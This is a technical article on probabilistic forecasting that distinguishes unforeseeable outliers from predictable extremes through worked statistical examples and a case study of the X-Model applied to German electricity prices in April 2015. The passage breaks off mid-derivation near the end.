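# Telling Unforeseeable Outliers from Predictable Extreme Events in Probabilistic Forecasting

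## What makes a rare outcome foreseeable

A probabilistic forecast gives how likely each possible value of a future quantity is, such as tomorrow's electricity price at one in the afternoon or next Tuesday's highest temperature in a particular town. Weather services, energy traders, central banks and insurers use these forecasts because they can learn little about the risk of an expensive surprise from a single best guess. The full set of probabilities is called the predictive distribution. Its density, called the predictive density, is the curve whose area over a range is the probability that the value falls in that range.

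Probabilistic forecasts matter most, and are hardest to judge, when outcomes are extreme. Sometimes a forecast was right to give a price collapse or a record heatwave little weight, because no information available beforehand pointed to it. But some events are rare over the years and still fairly likely in a particular week, with signs visible beforehand. A forecaster who dismisses a foreseeable price spike as bad luck will probably miss the next one too, while one who rebuilds the model after every unforeseeable event will end up with predictive distributions too wide to be of much use.

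### Information sets and ideal forecasts

Whether an event was foreseeable depends on the information available to the forecaster. Forecasting theory calls this the information set: everything a forecaster could use at the moment of issuing the forecast. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes it broadly as the "data, expertise, theories and assumptions at hand". For example, a wind forecast published an hour after an electricity auction closes is outside the information set for that auction, however relevant it would have been.

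In Gneiting and Ranjan's notation, a predictive distribution F is ideal relative to an information set A if F equals the conditional distribution of the outcome Y given A. An ideal forecast uses all the information about Y in A, but it can still be imprecise. For example, a forecaster with no current information can issue an ideal forecast by stating the long-run distribution of the outcome every time. Real forecasts hardly ever reach this standard, as Gneiting and Ranjan remark, and nobody can observe the ideal forecast directly except in invented examples.

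### Three kinds of extreme

The word "extreme" describes an event's base rate, or climatological probability, which is how often the event occurs overall, regardless of current conditions. Definitions vary, but *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) follows common practice and counts any observation in the tails of the underlying population as extreme. Whether an event was foreseeable depends on its conditional probability, the probability given the information available on that occasion. *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events* (Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis, 2026) makes the same distinction for bursts in turbulent flow, where a position in the far tail clearly identifies an extreme but does not make it predictable. Prediction requires a precursor, a measurable quantity that changes reliably before the event.

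A predictable extreme is an outcome with a low base rate whose conditional probability was substantial when the forecast was issued. An unforeseeable outlier is an extreme outcome whose conditional probability was tiny even under the ideal forecast. A missed extreme is one that the available information pointed to but the issued forecast gave negligible probability. *Electricity Price Forecasting using Sale and Purchase Curves* (Ziel and Steinert, 2015) distinguishes statistical outliers from predictable spikes in German power prices. On a single April day, some hours were outliers and others were predictable spikes.

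A missed extreme and an unforeseeable outlier look the same to the forecaster, because in both cases the forecast gave the outcome almost no probability. They differ in whether the ideal forecast would have given the outcome a higher probability. Nobody has the ideal forecast, so most methods for telling the two apart try to estimate it or do without it.

All three kinds are real events, unlike data errors. If a clerk types a temperature of 49.6 °C as 94.6 °C, the recorded temperature never occurred, so forecasters should correct or delete it, and no predictive distribution for temperature should be widened to include it. An unforeseeable outlier may look just as absurd on a chart, but it belongs in the record because it is evidence of how extreme outcomes can be.

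### The same outcome as either kind

Lerch and colleagues use a small model in which the ideal forecast is known exactly. Let Y = μ + noise, where μ and the noise are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. We can think of μ as the part of tomorrow's outcome that today's information reveals, and the noise as the part that nobody learns until the outcome occurs. The variances add to 1, so over the long run Y follows the standard normal distribution.

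Call Y extreme when it exceeds 2. The base rate is then 2.3%, or about one occasion in 44, and a forecaster who knows nothing about μ should state that figure every time. For a forecaster who sees μ, the ideal forecast is a normal distribution centred on μ with variance 2/3, which is a standard deviation of 0.816. The probability of an extreme becomes

P(Y > 2 | μ) = 1 − Φ((2 − μ) / 0.816),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If μ = 1, the threshold lies 1.22 standard deviations above the centre of the forecast and the probability is about 11%. If μ = −0.5, it lies 3.06 standard deviations above the centre and the probability is about 0.1%. So an outcome of 2.1 is a predictable extreme on the day when μ = 1 and an unforeseeable outlier on the day when μ = −0.5. A histogram of past outcomes puts both days in the same bar.

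The forecaster who sees μ = 1 can still miss the extreme by underestimating the noise. If this forecaster takes the noise variance to be 0.1 instead of 2/3, the forecast probability of exceeding 2 falls from the 11% supported by the available information to about 0.08%, which is lower than the correct probability for the day when μ = −0.5.

Outliers and predictable extremes are best understood as two ends of a scale. No agreed threshold separates a tiny conditional probability from a substantial one, and most extremes in this model fall somewhere between. Lerch and colleagues derive the distribution of μ given the outcome. When Y is 2, μ was on average 2/3, which corresponds to a conditional probability of about 5%, roughly double the base rate. Whether that counts as foreseeable depends a good deal on the consequences of a warning and of a miss.

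An unforeseeable outcome can still be possible. Hourly electricity prices give 8,760 outcomes a year, so if every hour had a true 0.1% chance of an extreme price, about nine would occur each year on average. Whether any of them counts as a "black swan" is a separate dispute.

A rare outcome can also be foreseeable from its spread alone, even when its expected level gives no warning. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) contains an example in which Y is normal with mean 0 and a variance that changes at random. One forecaster sees the current variance and issues a normal distribution. Another knows only how the variance behaves in general and issues a t-distribution, whose tails are heavier partly because this forecaster doesn't know when the variance is high. Both forecasts are ideal given the information each forecaster has. With a t-distribution of four degrees of freedom,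 the less informed forecaster always gives Y above 4 a probability of 0.8%. The better informed one gives it 5.5% when the standard deviation is 2.5, and about 0.003% when the standard deviation is 1.

Physical systems show the same range. Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning*, simulated a two-dimensional turbulent flow and defined as extreme the top 1% of its enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling. They trained a generative model to produce ensembles, which are sets of possible futures sampled from the predictive distribution. For each of 211 extremes, they found the longest lead time at which the forecast still beat the long-run distribution. They measured these horizons in Lyapunov times, each roughly how long a tiny error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. Although all the events met the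 same cut-off, most lost all predictability within one or two Lyapunov times, while a few stayed predictable for more than four. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how long certain clusters of vortices hold together before the event. The horizons depend on one trained model, and a better model might lengthen some of them, but the split between more and less predictable events agreed with rankings from ensembles run on the flow's actual equations.

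### How new information changes the label

Because the definitions refer to an information set, an unforeseeable outlier can become a predictable extreme when that set grows. In the earlier example with μ = −0.5, the chance of exceeding 2 was 0.1%. Suppose a new instrument measures a component of the noise with variance 1/2, leaving only 1/6 unexplained. If the instrument reads 2, the ideal forecast moves to a centre of 1.5 with variance 1/6, and the probability of exceeding 2 rises to 11%. A reading that high is itself rare (about one in 430), so the surprise now comes earlier, when the instrument is read, which may leave time to act.

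An extreme weather event can become foreseeable as it approaches. In late June 2021 the town of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, the highest temperature ever recorded in Canada, in a month when its average daily maximum is 22 °C. Emerton, Brimicombe and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the unprecedented*, compared the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with the model's own climatology, 1,200 forecasts for the same place and season over twenty years. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble began to show consistently that temperatures might pass the maximum of that climatology. By 23 June, five days before the peak period, all 50 members passed it, so an outcome with a base rate of zero in 1,200 had a conditional frequency of 50 in 50. That did not make it certain, and the forecasts were still below the temperatures that followed, but the heatwave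 was clearly foreseeable from the information available on 23 June. The record heat may well have been unforeseeable a month earlier, even though seasonal forecasts from April and May gave a 50–70% chance of a June in the warmest fifth.

In ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), Linus Magnusson describes a late-June heatwave that broke all-time temperature records in several central and northern European countries. By definition, no earlier day was as hot as a new record, so a base rate calculated from raw counts would give every new record a probability of zero.

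A better model can also change whether an event counts as an outlier or a missed extreme. If the information set includes theories, as Gneiting and Ranjan have it, then an event that only a model not yet built could have predicted was an outlier at the time. If the model existed and forecasters ignored it, the event was a missed extreme. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025 with winds of 185 miles per hour, is close to the line between the two. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a week before landfall the forecast models disagreed about where the storm would go, and that one model that got both the path and the Category 5 intensity right was a new AI-based model from Google DeepMind. When many models disagree, one will often be right by luck. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, found that the DeepMind model outperformed the others over the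 whole season, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But forecasters choosing between models that week did not yet have the season's results.

Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether a forecast's errors came from the data or the model. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tuned GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to match weather that had already happened. Adjusting the starting state of the atmosphere, the model's internal weights, or a mixture of the two gave similar improvements. To separate the two sources of error, they added a second model, Pangu-Weather, and accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' error reductions from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes were closer to real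 corrections of the data. Because all of this tuning used the outcome, it shows that a different starting state or different weights could have produced a better forecast, but not whether anyone could have known which changes to make beforehand.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match the frequencies later observed, so events given an 11% probability should occur about 11% of the time. The usual check is the probability integral transform (PIT), the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome. This is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. For Y = 2 in the Gaussian model, the PIT is 0.977 for the forecaster who knows nothing about μ, 0.89 for the one who sees μ = 1, and 0.999 for the one who sees μ = −0.5. Over many occasions, a calibrated forecast produces PIT values spread evenly between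 0 and 1.

A forecaster can be calibrated without using the available information. Someone who knows μ but ignores it and issues the standard normal distribution every day is perfectly calibrated, yet when μ = 1 gives a probability of 2.3% instead of the 11% that μ would support. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), calibrated forecasts differ in sharpness, meaning how concentrated they are, only because they are based on different information. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter requirement, calibration relative to an information set, under which the PIT values must be both uniform and independent of that information. The forecaster who ignores μ does not meet this requirement, because the PIT values tend to be high when μ is high.

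A proper scoring rule gives a predictive distribution a numerical score once the outcome is known. The expected score is best when the forecaster states the true distribution. Some writers treat higher scores as better and others lower ones (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*); here lower is better. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved a result that bears directly on foreseeability. If one information set contains another, the ideal forecast from the larger set has an expected score at least as good as the ideal forecast from the smaller one. Under a strictly proper rule, whose expected score only the true distribution optimises, the two forecasts tie only when the extra information leaves the predictive distribution unchanged. Squared error of the mean behaves similarly. In a simulation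 of 10,000 cases from the Gaussian model, Lerch and colleagues measured 0.67 for the forecaster who sees μ and 0.99 for the one who does not.

The guarantee holds on average but can fail on any single day. If μ = −0.5 and Y still exceeds 2, the informed forecaster had given the event a probability of 0.1% and the ignorant one 2.3%, so the ignorant forecaster looks better that day.

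## A worked case: German electricity prices on 12 April 2015

Ziel and Steinert found both outliers and predictable spikes in the German and Austrian electricity market on Sunday 12 April 2015, a week after Easter. Electricity for the hour after midnight cost −14.47 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh). A negative price means that sellers pay buyers to take the power. The price fell to −79.94 in the early afternoon and was back up to 31.93 by eight in the evening. Every price in the week before had been between 12.00 and 69.03.

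Ziel and Steinert made their forecasts with the X-Model, named after the shape of the crossing supply and demand curves. Most statistical methods forecast electricity prices from past prices. The X-Model forecasts the bids that buyers and sellers will submit and calculates the price from those, so we can trace why it assigns a high or low probability to a price collapse in a particular hour.

### How an auction sets the price

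The exchange EPEX Spot sets the prices in an auction at noon for the 24 hours of the next day. Sellers state how much power they will supply, and buyers how much they will take, at prices from −500 to 3,000 euros. For each hour, the exchange adds up the offers into a sale curve S(p), the total volume on offer at price p or less, and the bids into a purchase curve D(p), the total volume that buyers want at price p or more. The hour's price is the p at which S(p) = D(p), and all trades take place at that price.

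How far the price moves after a shock depends on how many bids lie near the crossing. If wind farms offer one gigawatt (GW) more than expected, the price falls until enough other sellers drop out and enough buyers come in to absorb the extra power, and it falls much further where bids are sparse. In Ziel and Steinert's data, from October 2012 to April 2015, the average sale curve has 1 GW of offers between 36.2 and 42.4 euros, a range of about 6 euros. Around and below zero, 1 GW of offers is spread from −55.1 to 1.3 euros, a range of about 56 euros.

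The official calculation is more complicated because it links several national markets and handles orders that span many hours. Ziel and Steinert treated every bid as an order for a single hour. With this simplification, the price at which the actual supply and demand curves crossed was within 1 euro of the official price in 99.8% of hours.

### From bids to a predictive distribution

Bids are priced in steps of 0.1 euros, so there are 35,001 possible prices, too many to forecast the volume at each. Ziel and Steinert therefore grouped the prices into classes by cutting the average sale and purchase curves into slices of 1,000 megawatts (MW). This gave 16 price classes on each side of the market, which are narrower where bids are denser. One class contains only offers at −500 euros and another only bids at 3,000 euros. These two hold large volumes because they include bids from participants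 who want to trade at any price, as well as net imports and exports.

Ziel and Steinert then forecast the next day's volume for each class and hour with a separate linear regression, making 768 regressions. The candidate inputs are the volumes of the same class at the same hour over the past 36 days, volumes in other classes and hours over shorter spans, recent prices and traded volumes, and the day of the week. The inputs also include the planned output of conventional, wind and solar plants for the next day, which traders can look up before the auction. Only a few of these inputs are likely to matter for any one class, so Ziel and Steinert used the lasso, which penalises large coefficients and sets many to zero. They fitted the model for each day to the previous two years of data.

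To turn the class volumes back into curves, they first drew at random which prices would receive a bid, based on how often each price had attracted bids in the past. They then spread each class's volume over those prices in proportion to the average past volume at each. The random draw matters because even a tiny bid can change the market price a lot where bids are sparse. In their invented example, moving 0.1 MW of offers from 10 euros to 9.9 changes the market price from 1.60 to 7.98. The method also reproduces traders' preference for round numbers. Prices within half a euro of zero occurred in 0.63% of hours, roughly ten times as often as prices in the one-euro bands on either side, a spike that a smooth density would miss.

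Intersecting the two rebuilt curves gives one price for each hour. To get a whole distribution, Ziel and Steinert used a bootstrap, which simulates a model's future errors by reusing its past ones. Each past day has a set of errors, the gaps between fitted and actual volumes in every class and hour. Each bootstrap sample adds the complete set from one randomly chosen day to tomorrow's volume forecasts, then rebuilds the curves and intersects them. Keeping a day's errors together preserves the correlations between them. For example, a volume forecast that is too high at noon will often be too high at one o'clock as well. Ziel and Steinert drew 10,000 samples. The forecast probability of a price below −50 in a given hour is the share of that hour's 10,000 simulated prices that fall below −50.

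A model of past prices can learn about extremes only from the few that occurred. Traders bid at extreme prices even in auctions that end at an ordinary price, and the X-Model uses all those bids. It can therefore assign a reasoned probability to a price the market has never reached.

### Why the density skews

To see how the curves shape the density, suppose a single curve relating price to volume captures all the price response and has a kink at 20 euros. Above the kink, the price rises by 2 euros for each extra GW, and below it, the price falls by 25 euros for each GW lost. Suppose also the error in the volume forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 1 GW, regardless of the forecast volume.

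A price of −5 lies exactly 1 GW below the kink. If the forecast volume is x GW above the kink, the price ends below −5 only when the volume falls short by more than x + 1 GW, so

P(price < −5) = Φ(−(x + 1)).

Three GW above the kink, the forecast price is 26 euros and the probability of a price below −5 euros is about 0.003%, or one in 32,000. Half a GW above the kink, the forecast is 21 euros and the probability is about 6.7%, or one in 15. A price below −5 euros would be an unforeseeable outlier in the first case and a predictable extreme in the second, although both forecasts look like ordinary prices.

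| Forecast volume above the kink | Forecast price (median) | 5% of prices fall below | 5% of prices fall above | Probability of a price below −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 26 | 22.7 | 29.3 | 0.003% |
| 1.5 GW | 23 | 16.4 | 26.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 GW | 21 | −8.6 | 24.3 | 6.7% |
| 0 GW | 20 | −21.1 | 23.3 | 15.9% |

As the forecast drops from 26 to 20, the upper end of the range stays about 3 euros above the median, while the lower end falls from 3 euros below the median to 41 below. The volume errors are symmetric throughout, so all the skew comes from the curve, which turns a surplus and a shortfall of the same size into very different price changes.

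A constant-shape density cannot reproduce this, even with the right mean and spread. At half a GW above the kink, the price distribution has a mean of 16.5 euros and a standard deviation of 11.1. A normal density with those values gives a price below −5 a probability of 2.6%, less than half the correct figure. It also gives a price above 30 a probability of 11%, although such a price would require a volume error of 4.5 GW, which has a probability of about 0.0003%.

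Real curves can also flatten again at lower prices. On 12 April, sellers had offered a large volume near −65 euros, and at 13:00 the sale curve was almost flat around that price. The price had fallen by 60 euros since noon, but it fell by only 15 more in the following hour.

*Using published bid/ask curves to error dress spot electricity price forecasts* (Steinbakk, Lenkoski and colleagues, 2018) tests the same mechanism on real data from Nord Pool, the Nordic electricity exchange. The method starts from an existing price forecast and uses the latest published sale curve to convert it into a volume. It then adds normally distributed volume errors and converts the results back into prices. Nord Pool relies mainly on cheap hydropower, so its sale curve is flat except at high volumes, where it is steep, and the dangerous skew is towards high prices. The paper compares this method with one that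 adds past price errors to every forecast, regardless of the forecast's level.

Prices above 50 euros occurred in 1.14% of hours. Among the hours in which a method gave such a price a probability above 10%, the curve-based probabilities matched the observed frequencies considerably better than the simpler method's. The gain was small when averaged over all hours, with a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 1.00 for the curve-based method and 1.05 for the simpler one. The CRPS is a proper score that compares the whole predictive distribution with the outcome. The left tail of the curve-based distribution was slightly too thin.

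Steinbakk and colleagues also found that volume errors shrink as the forecast price approaches the steep part of the curve. This makes the skew weaker than in the invented example, where the errors are the same size everywhere. If the standard deviation of the errors fell to 0.7 GW near the kink, the 6.7% would become about 1.6%, still some 500 times the probability at 3 GW.

### The forecasts for 12 April

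For 12 April, the X-Model's range of likely prices was narrow just after midnight, became wider and left-skewed from about five in the morning, and was widest at 14:00, the hour with the lowest price that day. By evening it was narrower and nearly symmetric again.

The negative prices of the first few hours fell outside the forecasts, and Ziel and Steinert call them "classical outliers". The price dropped again from −4.96 euros at noon to −65.06 at 13:00 (the paper also gives it as −65.02), but this time it stayed inside the X-Model's 99% prediction interval. The forecast curves for 13:00 crossed where bids were sparse on both sides and even sparser at lower prices, so a moderate rise in supply or fall in demand could push the price down a long way. At 19:00 the curves crossed near 28 euros, and there were enough sell offers up to 50 or 60 euros to absorb a small shock.

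For a single price, falling inside a 99% interval is only a weak success for the forecast. The interval leaves out 0.5% on each side, so the X-Model gave a price of −65 or lower a probability of at least 0.5%, and probably not much more, since Ziel and Steinert note that the price lay only in the 99% interval. A negative price of some size was clearly predictable from the model. Ziel and Steinert describe its probability from 13:00 to 15:00 as quite large, without giving a figure. A negative afternoon price was therefore a predictable extreme, while a fall as deep as −65 was nearer the middle of the scale between predictable extremes and unforeseeable outliers.

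Ziel and Steinert compared these forecasts with two benchmarks. The weekly persistence model takes the price at the same hour a week earlier and adds normal errors. It therefore centred its forecasts for 12 April on the positive prices of Easter Sunday, and its density had the same symmetric shape as on any other day. The other benchmark, a two-regime switching model, mixes two normal densities, weighted by the estimated probability that the market is in each regime. Its inputs were past prices and planned generation, including wind and solar. Its density became left-skewed at 14:00 and 15:00, which correctly warned of a possible fall in prices, but it greatly underestimated the size of the fall.

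Both benchmarks also missed the negative prices of the early hours. That all three models missed them is some evidence that the prices were an outlier, but the available information could still have contained a sign of them. EXAA, an Austrian exchange, publishes prices for the same market and the same hours at 10:20 each morning, before the noon auction. Over the 169 days of the test, using the EXAA price as the forecast gave an average absolute error of 3.26 euros. The X-Model, which didn't use EXAA prices, had an error of 4.35, compared with 8.83 for the regime-switching model and 10.66 for persistence. The EXAA price, which every bidder could see, might have pointed to the early negative prices too, but Ziel and Steinert don't report what it was for those hours.

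The X-Model also had no input for public holidays, and Ziel and Steinert say that it performs relatively poorly on days such as Christmas. Its forecasts for 12 April could draw on bids from Easter Sunday, seven days earlier, without treating that day as unusual. It is unknown whether this affected the forecasts for the early hours, but it is another reason to think that some of those hours may have been missed extremes.

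### How often the tails were right

Ziel and Steinert also checked the forecasts over the whole test period, from 1 November 2014 to 19 April 2015. They divided each predictive distribution into 100 slices of equal probability and counted how often the outcome fell into each slice, which gives a histogram of PIT values. If the forecasts were calibrated, each slice would contain about 40 of the roughly 4,000 hourly outcomes.

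The slices at the two ends each held more than 1.5 times their expected share, or over 60 outcomes, while the slices from about 20% to 60% held too few. So the X-Model's tail probabilities were too small, as Ziel and Steinert acknowledge, even though its densities skewed in the right direction on 12 April. More than a third of the outcomes in the end slices would not have been there under a calibrated forecast, so a price that looked like an outlier because it fell in the X-Model's extreme tail often reflected a flaw in the forecast and not just bad luck.

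Ziel and Steinert do not explain the excess. One likely source is the bootstrap, which draws on errors from the same two years of data used to fit the regressions. These errors tend to be smaller than errors on new days. The model also assumes that the errors for each class and hour have constant variance, which would make its range too narrow in volatile weeks.

Ziel and Steinert hand-picked the days they show in detail, so these days are weaker evidence than the histogram. They chose 12 April 2015 and 24 March 2015 because those days had the largest downward and upward price spikes of the test period, and 19 December 2014 to show how the model handles prices that cluster at round numbers. This is a sensible way to illustrate a method, but choosing days by their outcomes hides false alarms. A model that produced a strongly left-skewed density every Sunday would look just as good on 12 April.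 The histogram includes the false alarms but pools them with thousands of ordinary hours, so it cannot show whether negative prices occurred about one time in ten when the model gave them a 10% probability.

### What later versions changed

Ziel and Steinert first extended the horizon from one day to three years in *Probabilistic Mid- and Long-Term Electricity Price Forecasting* (2017). Because no wind forecast exists for a particular afternoon two years ahead, they simulated weather, consumption and generation, then the expectations that traders would form from them, and finally the bids. Across 10,000 simulations starting on 20 April 2015, prices were negative in an average of 0.77% of hours up to the end of November 2016, compared with an actual share of 0.88%. The simulated base rate was close to the actual one, but this shows little about whether the model could identify which hours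 would have negative prices.

The long simulations can also give probabilities for runs of hours. German law at the time cut subsidies to renewable producers when the price stayed negative for six hours in a row. Separate forecasts for each hour cannot give the probability of such a run, because it depends on how prices in different hours move together. For the winter of 2015–16, Ziel and Steinert always put this probability below 3%, with the highest values around Christmas.

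Kulakov (2019), in *X-model*, changed how the model represents the curves by moving all the price response to the supply side, as in the kinked example. At each price, the new sale curve includes the demand that has dropped out by that price, so demand becomes a single number and the market price stays the same. For German prices in 2017, this cut the average absolute error from 6.21 to 5.12 euros and the computing time from 4.34 to 1.40 minutes. Kulakov attributes the better accuracy to the lower influence of outliers in the bid data, such as implausibly large volumes at the price limits, but does not report how often prices fell inside the prediction intervals, so it is unclear whether the thin tails improved.

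Forecasts of the volume in each price class generally don't add up to a separate forecast of the cumulative curve. Ghelasi and Ziel (2023), in *Hierarchical forecasting for aggregated curves*, adjusted both sets of forecasts to make them consistent, which improved the accuracy of the predicted curves in the German auction.

The most thorough comparison so far is *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025), which covers Germany, France and Italy in 2024. Koechlin, Bovera and Secchi replaced the price classes with a few typical curve shapes and forecast how strongly each shape would appear the next day. This method predicted prices better than price classes did in all three countries. In Germany, however, a good regression on past prices and on load, wind and solar forecasts still did best, with an average absolute error of 13.40 euros. The error was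 15.53 euros for the best version with curve shapes and 16.32 for the best version with price classes. The curve-based methods were most useful in France around midday, when zero and negative prices are most common. For the hour from 15:00, their average error was about 12 euros, against 16.61 for the best model of past prices.

Koechlin and colleagues also found that a model can forecast the curves well and still forecast prices badly. In Germany, the price-class versions that used past bids from other hours, as the original X-Model does, were among the better ones at forecasting the curves. But their root mean squared price errors, which give extra weight to large misses, were 41 and 43 euros, about as bad as copying the price from an earlier day. This may be because the curve is kinked, so that where bids are sparse, a small error in the curve becomes a large error in the price. A method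 that passes volume errors through the curve can therefore magnify its own errors along with the real uncertainty. Koechlin and colleagues tested only single-value forecasts and left open whether modelling uncertainty in the curves improves probabilistic price forecasts.

Gutierrez and Silvente (2026), in *Parametric and Generative Forecasts of EPEX Day-Ahead Energy Market Curves*, drew random samples of entire curves for the French market without bootstrapping regression errors. They used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Their main practical test was the profit of a battery operator large enough to move the price, who needs to know how the price would respond to each trade. The samples led to higher profits than their single-curve forecasts did. Gutierrez and Silvente treated the prices implied by the sampled curves as a secondary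 check.

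## Measuring how much of a rare event the information can foresee

In the kinked-curve example, the probability of a price below −5 euros ranged from 0.003% to 15.9%, depending on the forecast volume. For any rare event, a useful first step is to estimate how much its conditional probability varies around the base rate. If it hardly varies, nearly every occurrence will be a surprise, and better modelling of the same information will not help much. A forecaster who states the base rate every day when the probability varies a lot will miss events for which the information indicated a higher risk.

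### How far the probability moves

Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, work out how predictable a rare event is in a version of the Gaussian model from the first section. Let s² be the variance of μ, the part of the outcome that today's information reveals, and σ² the variance of the noise. Over many days, the conditional probability of exceeding a threshold averages out to the base rate p. How much it varies around p depends on the noise-to-signal ratio η² = σ²/s². In the first section, σ² was 2/3 and s² was 1/3, so η² was 2. As η² grows without limit, μ varies little relative to the noise, and the conditional probability approaches p every day. As η² falls to zero, μ determines the outcome, so the probability approaches 1 on a fraction p of days and 0 on the rest.

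The Brier score turns this movement into a measure of skill. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Someone who always states the base rate scores p(1 − p) on average, a quantity that meteorologists call the uncertainty. The ideal forecast scores

p(1 − p) − Var(conditional probability).

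The variance on the right is the resolution. A real forecast's score also includes a penalty for poor calibration, confusingly named reliability. Dividing the ideal forecast's resolution by the uncertainty gives 0 if the information doesn't help predict the event and 1 if it fully determines whether the event happens.

The table applies this to a threshold of 2 when Y has a total variance of 1, so the base rate is always 2.3%.

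| Noise-to-signal ratio | Standard deviation of the conditional probability | Resolution as a share of uncertainty | Average conditional probability before the exceedances that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 8% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 16% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 9.6% | 42% | 43% |
| Pure signal | 14.9% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is probably the easiest to interpret. Days with a high conditional probability produce more than their share of events, so the average conditional probability over the events exceeds the base rate by the resolution divided by p. At a ratio of 2, the information explains a third of the variance of Y, but the extremes are still mostly unpredictable, because the exceedances that occurred had an average probability of only 10% beforehand.

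Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the base rate to 0.135%. At the same ratio of 2, the exceedances that occur had an average probability of 2.2% beforehand. This is much smaller than the probability at the lower threshold, but it is 16 times the base rate, compared with 4.5 times before. The resolution falls from 8% to 2% of the uncertainty. As the event gets rarer, the information therefore separates dangerous days from safe ones more sharply, while the chance of the event on a dangerous day keeps shrinking. One paper can therefore report that extremes are more predictable than ordinary events and another that they are less predictable, and both can be right.

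### Estimating the movement from past data

With real data the conditional probability is unknown, but a forecaster can group past occasions by what was known at the time and count how often the event followed in each group. The variance of these frequencies around the base rate, weighted by group size, estimates the resolution of that information.

Small groups inflate the estimate of resolution. Suppose a forecaster sorts 2,000 days into 20 groups using worthless information. The event frequencies will still differ between groups by chance, and the apparent resolution will average about 1% of the uncertainty. With 200 groups of ten days, it will average 10%, more than the ideal forecast achieves in the table at a ratio of 2. The forecaster can check for this by shuffling the group labels many times, recomputing the estimate each time, and trusting the original estimate only if it is well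 above the shuffled ones.

*Predictability of extreme events in social media* (Miotto and Altmann, 2014) uses this kind of shuffling with a different measure. It considers yes/no warnings and proves that, for given groups, the best strategy is to warn first about the group with the highest event frequency, then the next highest, and so on. No other rule based on the same groups catches more events for the same number of false alarms. Miotto and Altmann treat this strategy's score as a property of the system and the information, independent of any forecaster's skill. The score is 0 for a useless ranking and 100% for a perfect one. It equals twice the AUC (area under the curve) minus one, where the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event ranks above a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half.

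About 6% of the YouTube videos in the data had more than 1,000 views after 20 days. The day of the week a video appeared scored 3% for predicting which videos these would be, its category scored 31%, and its views after three days scored 90%. Since views are cumulative, some of that 90% may come from videos that had already passed 1,000 by then. For papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, the number of authors scored 19% for predicting the 1% with at least 7,500 views after two years, and papers with fewer authors did better.

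Miotto and Altmann found that the score rose with the threshold in all four of their datasets, which they attribute to differences between the tails of the groups. If the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x in one group and like 1/x^1.5 in another, an event is 10 times as likely in the first group at x = 100 and 100 times as likely at x = 10,000. But their score depends only on the ranking of the groups, so it can be high even when every probability is small. It can also be much higher than the resolution. They illustrate the method with three equal groups whose event frequencies are 10%, 20% and 30%. The ranking score is 28%, while the resolution is about 4% of the uncertainty.

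### Heavy tails that come from missing information

Pooling groups with different tails also changes the shape of the overall distribution. As with the t-distribution in the first section, a long record of outcomes may have a heavy tail even though no single day's distribution does.

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) introduced a model that shows this exactly, and Allen and colleagues use it too. Let Y be exponential with rate D, so that P(Y > t | D) = e^(−Dt) and the mean is 1/D. Let D vary from day to day following a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 4, which has mean 1. (Allen and colleagues call the second parameter a scale, but their results hold only if it is a rate.) A forecaster who never sees D has to average over it:

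P(Y > t) = ∫ e^(−Dt) · (4⁴/Γ(4)) D³ e^(−4D) dD = (4 / (4 + t))⁴ = (1 + t/4)^(−4).

The exponential decay has become a power law. The heavy tail is correct for someone who does not know D, and no amount of data on Y alone will remove it.

An outcome above 10 has a base rate of 0.67%. Its probability is 1.8% for a forecaster who sees D = 0.4 and 0.005% for one who sees D = 1, which is about 400 times lower. The probability is higher still on the rare days when D is very small, and the outcomes above 10 that occur had an average conditional probability of 11.6%. As the threshold rises, this average levels off at 1/16, or about 6%, whereas in the Gaussian model it falls towards zero. It levels off because the most extreme outcomes come overwhelmingly from days when the scale of Y was large, and the informed forecaster could see that.

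The model also shows that forecast probabilities can vary without reflecting any foresight. Allen and colleagues describe a misinformed forecaster who issues an exponential distribution whose rate is drawn from the same gamma distribution as D, but independently of D. The resulting probabilities vary as much as the ideal ones and have the right average, but they are unrelated to the outcomes. Measuring foresight therefore requires comparing the probabilities with what happened.

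### Learning about extremes from ordinary days

There are two common ways to estimate the probability of exceeding a threshold. Direct classification labels each past outcome by whether it exceeded the threshold and trains a model to predict that label. The other approach fits a full predictive distribution to the measured values and calculates the probability above the threshold from it. Classification treats a wind speed just below the threshold the same as a dead calm, although it seems the more focused method.

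Baggio and Muzy calculated what this loses in the Gaussian model. They measured each method's error by the average squared gap between its estimated probability and the true conditional probability. With N past days, the classifier's information is proportional to roughly Np, the number of exceedances, while the distributional method learns from all N values. As events become rarer, the ratio of the distributional method's error to the classifier's shrinks in proportion to

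p ln(1/p).

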